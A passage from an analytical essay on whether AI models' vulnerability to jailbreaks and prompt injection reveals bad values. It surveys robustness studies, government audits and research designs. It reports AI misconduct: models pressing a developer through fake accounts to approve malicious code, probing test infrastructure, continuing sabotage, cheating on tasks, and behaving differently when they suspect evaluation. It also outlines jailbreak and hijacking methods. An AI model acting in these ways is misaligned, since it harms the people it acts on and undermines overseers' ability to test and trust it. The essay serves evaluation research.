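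The pooled link can't show that vulnerability and undesirability are causally connected. If the developer of family A made its 16 vulnerable models resistant and changed nothing else, eight of them would still be undesirable. People who compare well-known models usually know the family, so a link like this adds nothing to what they can learn from the name.

### Do transformers resist attacks better?

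The dispute over two kinds of image classifier shows how easily training can confound a comparison of architectures. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them using self-attention. Several early studies concluded that transformers were harder to attack.

Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that these studies had compared unequal models. One common comparison was between a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters and a transformer with about 86 million, and the models were often trained differently too. They instead compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size and almost equal accuracy on ordinary photographs.

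After adversarial training, the transformer kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet kept 26.4%. The researchers then changed the ResNet's activation function, a simple formula that each unit applies to its input. They replaced the original, which had a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth function that the transformer already used. The ResNet's accuracy under attack rose to 35.5%, matching the transformer's.

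A different attack covered up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. The ordinary transformer kept 47.7% accuracy, and the ordinary ResNet kept only 19.7%. But the transformer had been trained on heavily altered photographs, some with a piece of another photograph pasted in. A ResNet trained with two of the same kinds of alteration reached 52.4%.

Completely matching the training proved impossible. The ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The ResNet's recipe worked on the transformer but lowered its accuracy under one attack by 8.4 points. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticize this kind of matching because it can handicap one architecture. They trained each architecture with its own best recipe and found neither clearly better, though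 they tested unusual photographs and the models' confidence rather than adversarial attacks.

Someone choosing a classifier wants to know how good each architecture can be at its best. But Bai and colleagues' experiments are more useful for inferring a hidden fault from a difference in vulnerability, because that requires knowing what else could explain the difference.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, with a transformer of similar size, ViT-S. They gave both the same improvements: longer training, heavily altered photographs, better starting weights and a few convolutional layers at the input. They trained the networks only against small changes to every color value, but also tested them against changes limited by total size, measured in two ways.

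| Network | Accuracy under the attack used in training | Limit on squared changes ($p=2$) | Limit on summed changes ($p=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, basic version | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ViT-S, basic version | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T, improved version | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, improved version | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The convolutional network did better against the attack used in training, and the transformer did better against the other two. In nearly every comparison, the improvements made a larger difference than the choice of network. Comparing an improved transformer with a basic convolutional network would have reversed the ranking for the attack used in training.

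Later results also don't settle whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust. The best transformer in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) did only 2.2 points better under attack than the best convolutional network. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 training method that put transformers ahead. Architectural details do matter, since the redesigned networks in *Robust Principles* (2023) gained four to nine points over leading designs under the same training method. But we can predict little about how a classifier will do under attack from whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network.

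### How much data resistance takes

A classifier may also be vulnerable because it had too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that resistance can require far more data than ordinary accuracy. In their simplest case, an example consists of $d$ numbers. Each is a small signal, whose sign depends on the example's class, plus a large amount of random noise. A single training example is enough to classify new examples with at most 1% error. To do as well when an attacker may change every number by up to $\epsilon$, a classifier needs $n$ examples, where

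$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The range applies when $\epsilon$ is neither very small nor very large. If the examples have 100 times as many numbers, the classifier needs roughly ten times as many of them to resist attack, but one is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

With one training example, the classifier's estimate of each signal is mostly noise. This hardly matters on ordinary inputs, because the errors in thousands of estimates largely cancel out. But an attacker can shift each input value so that the errors add up. More examples make each estimate more accurate, which leaves the attacker less error to exploit.

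The lower limit on training examples holds for every learning method, but it depends on the kind of data. When every input value is either +1 or −1, somewhat like the black and white pixels of handwritten digits, a classifier that rounds its inputs needs no extra examples to resist attack. This helps explain why researchers made digit classifiers resistant long before they had much success with photographs.

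In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million computer-generated images to train a classifier for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. It reached 74% accuracy under attack, three points above the previous record. Resistance improved with larger networks, more images and more realistic images, all of which cost money. A developer with a smaller budget will therefore tend to produce a more vulnerable classifier, however careful the developer is.

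They also predict that accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small test, people agreed with the original labels on only about 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed some of them enough to fit another label. A classifier that matched every original label would disagree with people on the rest.

### Training data and luck in language models

For language models, the best controlled evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with small models that had the same architecture but had learned from 25 different collections of text, with three models per collection. Those three differed in their random starting parameters and in the order of the text. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each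 copy, which produced 150 models.

The choice of text explained 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the original training run explained 32%, and the order of the safety examples explained 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the share for text could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. Still, about half of the variation seems to have come from chance.

A developer could therefore train two models with the same data, architecture and safety method, and one could by chance be easier to jailbreak. That difference would not be evidence of carelessness. Chance might also affect the models' values, but Chang and colleagues measured only whether the models refused.

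### Models that lack the dangerous knowledge

Developers can also make a model look resistant by removing hazardous material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same architecture and amount of text for each. They trained one on ordinary data. For the others, they removed documents that seemed related to biological threats, up to about 9% of the total.

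The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology but about as well on other subjects. Attack strings could extract little of the hazardous knowledge because the models had never learned it. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, the filtered models recovered less of the knowledge than models with other safeguards did.

None of this shows that the filtered models were refusing to help. The researchers hadn't trained them to follow instructions or to refuse harmful ones. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well.

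A model's ignorance can prevent misuse, as can GPT-3.5 Turbo's inability to read encoded requests, but neither is evidence of good values. To compare models' values, we should choose models that know the same things.

Filtering training data can also change how models rank. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the released model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. A rival model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), so the removal moved Moonshot's model from above its rival to below it. The test measured skill, so the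 lower score doesn't mean that the model refused more often.

The previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3% on the same test. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write programs that exploit software flaws. But it didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 tasks, with their outside safeguards switched off. If we counted only that outcome as a successful attack, K3 would have a perfect safety record without having to refuse anything.

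### Does the method of safety training matter?

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) reports a marked difference between two kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The researchers used an automated search to build attack strings, called "triggers", and tried them on 13 open models.

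Triggers built on the fine-tuned models Vicuna and Guanaco worked on several of the fine-tuned models but had almost no effect on the six preference-optimized ones. The difference remained when the researchers built triggers directly on the target model. After 100 search steps, these triggers had raised the share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points in the fine-tuned models and not at all in two preference-optimized ones.

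The researchers fine-tuned a raw Llama 2 model on conversations that included answers from the preference-optimized Llama 2 chat model. The resulting copy refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the chat model, but it was much easier to break with a trigger. Ordinary questions wouldn't have revealed this difference. Because both models came from the same raw model, the difference must come from their later training.

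The difference may not come from the training method, however. Meta had also tested the chat model extensively by having people try to make it misbehave. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same raw 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with each method and found that preference optimization gave no advantage. They suggest that the model was too small or the data insufficient, but we would also expect this result if developers who use preference optimization simply do more safety work of every kind.

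*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) suggests that preference optimization can even weaken refusals if the comparisons mostly reward general helpfulness and include too few harmful requests. It is therefore not enough to know which method the developer used without knowing what the model was trained on.

### Are larger models harder to attack?

The effect of size is easier to isolate, because developers often release one model family in several sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify text. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was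 easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the models compared the lengths of two words.

These models had no safety training. The Qwen2.5 models did, and the larger ones resisted attack better at every step. Howe and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each example in adversarial training, so they suspect the same is true of safety training.

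To separate resistance from ability, the researchers scored each model only on items it handled correctly before the attack. For Qwen2.5, these were the harmful requests the model normally refused. The smallest model refused about 56% of harmful requests, and the largest refused 98%. This selection should have helped the smallest model, because the requests it was scored on were probably the ones it found easiest to refuse. It still did worse, so the advantage of size in this family is probably real.

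Other studies disagree about the effect of size, even within the same families. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), vulnerability fell steeply with size among Llama and Qwen models, but Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral didn't fit the pattern. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models were the mid-sized ones in their families, with 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), which tested attacks hidden in notices to pilots, found no trend. Attack success rates were between 52.9% and 63.9% for seven models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama did about as badly as a 70-billion-parameter one.

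Some of the disagreement probably comes from the attacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* found that two attacks written in meaningful text worked better on larger models, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. It attributes this to larger models being better at understanding and following the attacker's instructions. A larger model may also be better at recognizing a harmful request, so the effect of size could go either way. It is safer to compare models of similar size, or to estimate the effect separately for each model family and attack, because subtracting a fixed number of points from each model's score can't correct for size.

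### Attacks built on one model and used to rank others

An attack developed on one model often works best on that model and its close relatives. If testers use it to rank other models, they partly measure how much each one resembles the original target. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable. Attacks built on the first succeed 60% of the time against it and 20% against the second, while attacks built on the second do the reverse. Whichever model the testers use to build their attacks will look three times as vulnerable as the other.

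This happens with images as well as text. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that adversarial images made for convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers, and vice versa. A ranking based on images made for a ResNet would therefore favor transformers. Even closely related models can differ. Meade and colleagues found that triggers built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed against the 13-billion-parameter version.

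Chance differences in training can also change which attack works best. Chang and colleagues looked for the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on each of their models. When two models shared an original training run and differed only in the order of their safety examples, the same template was best for both 67% of the time. That fell to 27% when the models came from different runs on the same text. A tester who perfected a template on one model would therefore often not be using the best template for a very similar model.

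Testers can reduce the problem by building new attacks on each model with the same budget. Meade and colleagues did this, so transfer can't explain their whole result. Using many attacks also helps. Chang and colleagues took the 322 prompts that worked best on one model, a tenth of their set, and tried them on another model trained on the same text in a separate run. The prompts succeeded only about 7% less often on the second model, a much smaller drop than a tester might expect given how rarely the best template stayed the same.

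## What do audits of deployed systems tell us about the models inside them?

Customers and governments usually have only a finished product and can't train 150 copies of the model to see what makes it vulnerable. Auditors attack the product from outside to measure how hard it is to get harmful help from it. The result depends on the product's filters and access rules as well as on the model.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

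The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Every system failed, so they can be compared only by how much effort it took to break them. AISI describes testing two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. Breaking the earlier system took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

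Luck could explain part of a gap like this, because finding a jailbreak is a search. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break and the search is equally likely to succeed in any minute. The chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is then

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

A 40-fold gap in a given direction would arise by luck about 2.4% of the time, so the later system was probably harder to break. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence. Davies, *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's attack team, reports that one company's latest model takes about 30 minutes to break and another's takes about five hours. A tenfold gap in a given direction would arise by luck about 9% of the time, and more often if someone picked the pair because the gap was large. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". But AISI also found that some recent systems fell to basic jailbreaks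 that anyone could look up, which is hard to explain by luck.

The same system can also resist attacks well in one area and poorly in another. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI attributes such differences to how companies build safeguards. Some monitoring programs catch only one category of request, and a category is easier to block if it has few innocent uses. Some unevenness would also be natural in a model that cared about preventing harm, since it might guard most closely against the worst harms. But AISI also found gaps within categories, where systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, and it is hard to see a consistent set of values in that pattern.

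AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attack better. Using attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, it compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Capability explained only 9.7% of the variation in resistance (a correlation of about 0.31). It is therefore unlikely to be a strong confounder in comparisons across the industry, although size may still matter within one model family. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to converse with the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring program doesn't understand.

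AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defenses, and to which systems they choose to protect best. Its staff have helped several companies fix weaknesses, but it published no measure of effort that would let others check this judgment. It also warns readers not to use the report to compare particular models or developers. If AISI is right, a long attack time is mostly evidence of investment in security. It is evidence of a model's good character only if companies that invest in security also tend to produce better-behaved models.

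### What a filter hides

AISI credits recent progress both to safety training, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and to outside monitors, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which don't change the model.

Let $m$ be the chance that a model gives a harmful answer under attack, and $b$ the share of those answers that a filter blocks. The attack success rate for the whole system is

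$$s = m(1-b)$$

An auditor who measures only $s$ can't work out $m$. A system with a 3% success rate might contain a model that gives in 3% of the time and has no filter, or a model that always gives in and has a filter that blocks 97% of its harmful answers. A filter can also reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Model gives a harmful answer | Filter blocks | System's attack success rate |
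|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 95% | 3% |
| System B | 10% | No filter | 10% |

A parent choosing a chatbot for a child should prefer system A, at least where attacks are concerned, but a researcher comparing the models' reluctance to cause harm should prefer the model in system B. If both developers published their models' weights, anyone could run the models without the filter, and A's model would be easier to attack than B's.

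Attackers who have the weights can also easily remove a model's trained refusals, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's experts therefore broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the time they needed for poorly defended commercial systems. If a company published the weights of a well-behaved model that had previously taken seven hours to break, the attack time might fall to minutes. The model would be much more open to misuse, even though its parameters and values hadn't changed.

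### An audit that ranked models by country

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks covering subjects from software engineering to security.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In a simulated workplace, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their users' tasks. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,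 Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that in one of these tests, R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models.

Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, concluded that the weakness "isn't just technical" and that it showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. Someone quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) thought the audit confirmed that Chinese models in general are easier to subvert.

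The audit indicates that an email assistant built on R1-0528 with no added protection would have been much more likely to be hijacked than one built on a leading American model. But all three Chinese models came from one company, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the country from that of the company.

Another difference is that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI must therefore have tested those two through an online service, which may have had filters. Filters probably don't explain the whole gap, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. If it was one of the reference models, and the 8% is a simple average of no more than four models, its own rate was at most 32%, still far below 94%. This suggests a real difference in safety training.

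The audit also tested for political slant, a fault that can appear without an attack. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This result is better evidence of political slant than the jailbreaks are, because it measures the slant directly.

### A Chinese model that resisted

CAISI's later audit of another Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), shows how little a model's country of origin can predict. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from a Beijing company. The testers took 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, chose the one that worked best on each model in preliminary trials, and used it in new scenarios. They never hijacked GLM-5.2 this way.

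They also used an automated program that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models they tested but fewer than the American models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so its results are less general.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on the subject and the wording, so a single safety score would hide most of the variation. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when they were combined with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in 10 tasks that asked for working attacks on software flaws and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

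CAISI reports that, in its attack tests, the American models had the same outside safeguards as the versions available to the public. The testers ran the Chinese models on their own servers and added no safeguards, as a customer might. The tests fairly compare what users would get, but they are a poor comparison of the models themselves because only the American models had filters.

CAISI tested the abilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with the outside safeguards switched off. If it had also repeated the attacks on those versions, comparing the results would have shown how much the safeguards contributed.

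### Do attack tests and behavior tests agree?

If vulnerability reflects bad values, models that are easy to jailbreak should also misbehave more when nobody attacks them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Opus 4 in OpenAI's tests, and it also seemed better aligned on most measures in Anthropic's simulations of risky situations. This agreement is weak evidence of a link, because two unrelated rankings would order any given pair of models the same way half the time.

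Anthropic also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. Jailbreak tests measure nearly the same thing, so a link between jailbreak results and this finding would reveal little about other faults, such as deceiving an honest user.

The evidence from Claude Mythos 5 is less clear, because whether its attack results match its bad behavior depends on the task. During an AISI security test in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, Mythos 5 was by far the easiest of three Claude models to attack in a web browser, but not in coding or computer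 use.

Some behavior tests can't rank models because every model gets the same score. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the models, so the scores can't correlate with vulnerability to adversarial attack.

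In later tests, AISI again found no unprompted sabotage, so it also placed models in situations where sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. Because these rates differ, they could be compared with how vulnerable the same four models are to attack. But the comparison would cover only one developer's models, and differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

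Misbehavior can also appear where testers aren't looking for it. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A jailbreak test would probably have missed both this and Anthropic's four incidents.

### Models that suspect a test

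Another problem with behavior tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post, warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the post, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

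A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how behavior changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

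*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual fear that models behave better when they suspect someone is watching. Two experiments suggest that a model's understanding of the test's purpose matters most. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

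The other experiment also fits the idea that a model changes its behavior when it thinks it knows what the testers want to see, although its result initially seems to conflict with the earlier one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. One added line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which revealed part of the test's purpose. peralice calls the findings tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

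A model's awareness that it is being tested mostly weakens the evidence from good results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned and that 95% of aligned models pass a certain test. If 50% of misaligned models also pass, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 12%. If misaligned models recognize the test and 90% of them pass, a pass lowers it only to about 19%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a deceptive model able to recognize tests could look harmless until after its release. It argues that outside testers therefore need access to models' internal activity.

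A bad audit result is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident with the fake accounts. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat misbehavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

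Jailbreak tests are less affected by this problem in one respect. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon because it treats the request as a test, a criminal could still use those instructions, and can also tell the model that the request is a test. Refusals are weaker evidence, since a model might refuse an obvious test question and answer a better-disguised one.

Test awareness also complicates comparisons between developers. XenoSpectrum reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated incident because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Until recently, Chinese models showed almost no awareness of tests, but they came close to American levels within a few months, according to Chow in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026). If their scores on behavior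 tests improve over the same period, the models may only have become better at recognizing the tests.

### Judging the developer

A poor audit result can be good evidence about a developer even when it is little evidence about the model's values. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including terrorism and chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. If that jailbreak was public before the new model came out, DeepSeek either didn't test the model against it or released the model knowing it worked.

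Suppose a careful developer would leave such a hole open 5% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. Finding the hole would then be 12 times as likely if the developer were careless, which is enough to raise a 20% suspicion of carelessness to 75%. A new jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours would hardly raise the suspicion, because AISI's experts eventually broke the careful developers' systems too.

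A company that runs its model as a service can block a new attack after learning about it, so we can fairly ask how long the repair took. We should judge a company that has published a model's weights by what it knew at release, and by whether it was reasonable to publish a model with those abilities.

An audit can also make a responsible decision look bad. A developer may save its strongest defenses for its most capable system, or for requests about biology, because the possible harm is greatest there. An auditor who tests an older model on minor fraud will find it easy to break. The developer's priorities may still be sound, unless the older model can also do serious damage.

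A developer's failure to publish test results is weaker evidence of neglect than a vulnerability it has left unfixed. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, even though CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own for hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai may have worked on both without reporting it, although outsiders then have to test the model themselves to find out.

A developer that is careless about attacks might also be careless about its model's values, since the same managers set both budgets, but we can learn more about that from how the developer trained and tested the model's behavior. Good security doesn't guarantee good values either, since the company behind Claude Fable 5, which did very well in the FAR.AI audit, also made Mythos 5.

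## What study would justify the inference?

The simplest way to find out whether easily attacked models tend to have worse values is to measure both traits in many models and check whether they correlate. This is the weakest design, because models differ in many other ways. A stronger design is to change one trait in a model and check whether the other changes too.

### Correlations adjusted for capability

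One of those other differences is general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check how closely results on a safety test are related to it. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the weighted total that best captured the differences between the models. This capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the test scores. They correlated the models' ranks on capability with their ranks on each safety test.

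For TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 0.81. A developer could therefore score higher on it by building a more capable model and present the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

To compare vulnerability with misbehavior, we also have to remove the part of their correlation that capability explains. The usual tool is a partial correlation:

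$$r_{VB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{VB} - r_{VC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{VC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

$V$ is a model's vulnerability to attack, $B$ is its bad behavior when nobody is attacking, and $C$ is its capability. If $V$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.36 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with $C$, then the partial correlation between $V$ and $B$ controlling for $C$ is zero, because its numerator is 0.36 − (−0.6)(−0.6) = 0.

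Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made this kind of adjustment for up to 22 models from nine developers. They measured how well each model resisted prompt injection and how often it avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional dilemmas. After the adjustment, the correlation between the two was 0.28 across 21 models. We would expect a positive correlation if vulnerability were a sign of bad values, but this one could easily be chance. A study would need about 100 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size.

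Small samples can also produce strong correlations that disappear when more models are tested. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing harmless behavior in records of other agents' work and refusing harmful tasks or failing at them, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Adjusting for capability doesn't remove differences between developers. Among developers with at least three models in an expanded sample, developer identity accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in ranks on the blackmail and leaking test, and more than half on a jailbreak test. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so 22 models from nine developers provide much less evidence than 22 unrelated models would.

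### Matched pairs from one base model

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training two copies of one base model differently in only one respect. Betley and colleagues did this when they changed the reason users gave for wanting insecure code.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a method that suits this question well. Before the usual alignment training, they train a model on artificial documents that discuss its "model spec", a description of how it should behave. Two models with different specs can then adopt different values from identical alignment training. If one were easier to jailbreak, refusal training couldn't explain the difference, because both would have had the same training.

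The copies should come from the same finished base model. When Chang and colleagues gave copies of one base model the same safety examples in different orders, the copies failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models trained separately on the same text, the correlation was 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text. Repeating the original training with the same random seed produced models that were barely more alike than any two trained separately on that text.

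Chance still affects how often jailbreaks succeed, so the experiment needs several copies of each version. It also needs several base models in case one responds unusually.

Comparing successive versions of a model is less informative, because each stage of training changes many things at once. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing an attacker needed to break different versions of Tulu 3. The version trained only to imitate example answers was the hardest to break, and two further stages of training made the model easier to break. Treating vulnerability as a sign of bad values would imply that those stages made the model's values worse, but they might only have made it more willing to follow instructions.

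### Models with known flaws

Medical researchers evaluate a blood test by trying it on people known to have a disease and people known not to have it. AI researchers can do something similar by planting a flaw in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit mistakes in how it was scored and to hide that it did so. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded.

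*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some flattered every user, for example, and others subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. One of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool.

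The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. Naturally occurring flaws might be easier or harder to find than any of these planted behaviors.

These figures are hit rates, the share of flawed models in which the investigator finds the flaw. A test also has a false alarm rate, the share of sound models it wrongly flags. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behavior in all 56 models, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a false alarm rate. False alarms are a danger because one tool, which altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, often produced false confessions of misalignment.

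The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. To estimate it for jailbreaks, researchers could count how often jailbreaks succeed on flawed copies (hits) and on sound ones (false alarms). Indifference to people's safety would be a better choice of flaw than a habit of flattery, which has little to do with helping criminals.

### Improving a model's values

If bad values make models vulnerable, improving a model's values should make attacks fail more often. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) carried out the first half of an experiment that would test this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

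Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about the users' own dilemmas, worked about as well and produced the best behavior on a broader assessment. Because these conversations were so unlike the tests, the improvement is fairly good evidence that the model's values changed.

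Kutasov and colleagues describe how the training affected misbehavior and the models' understanding of Anthropic's principles, but not how it affected attack success rates. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether better values make a model harder to jailbreak. Comparing attack success rates before and after the training would be a natural next step.

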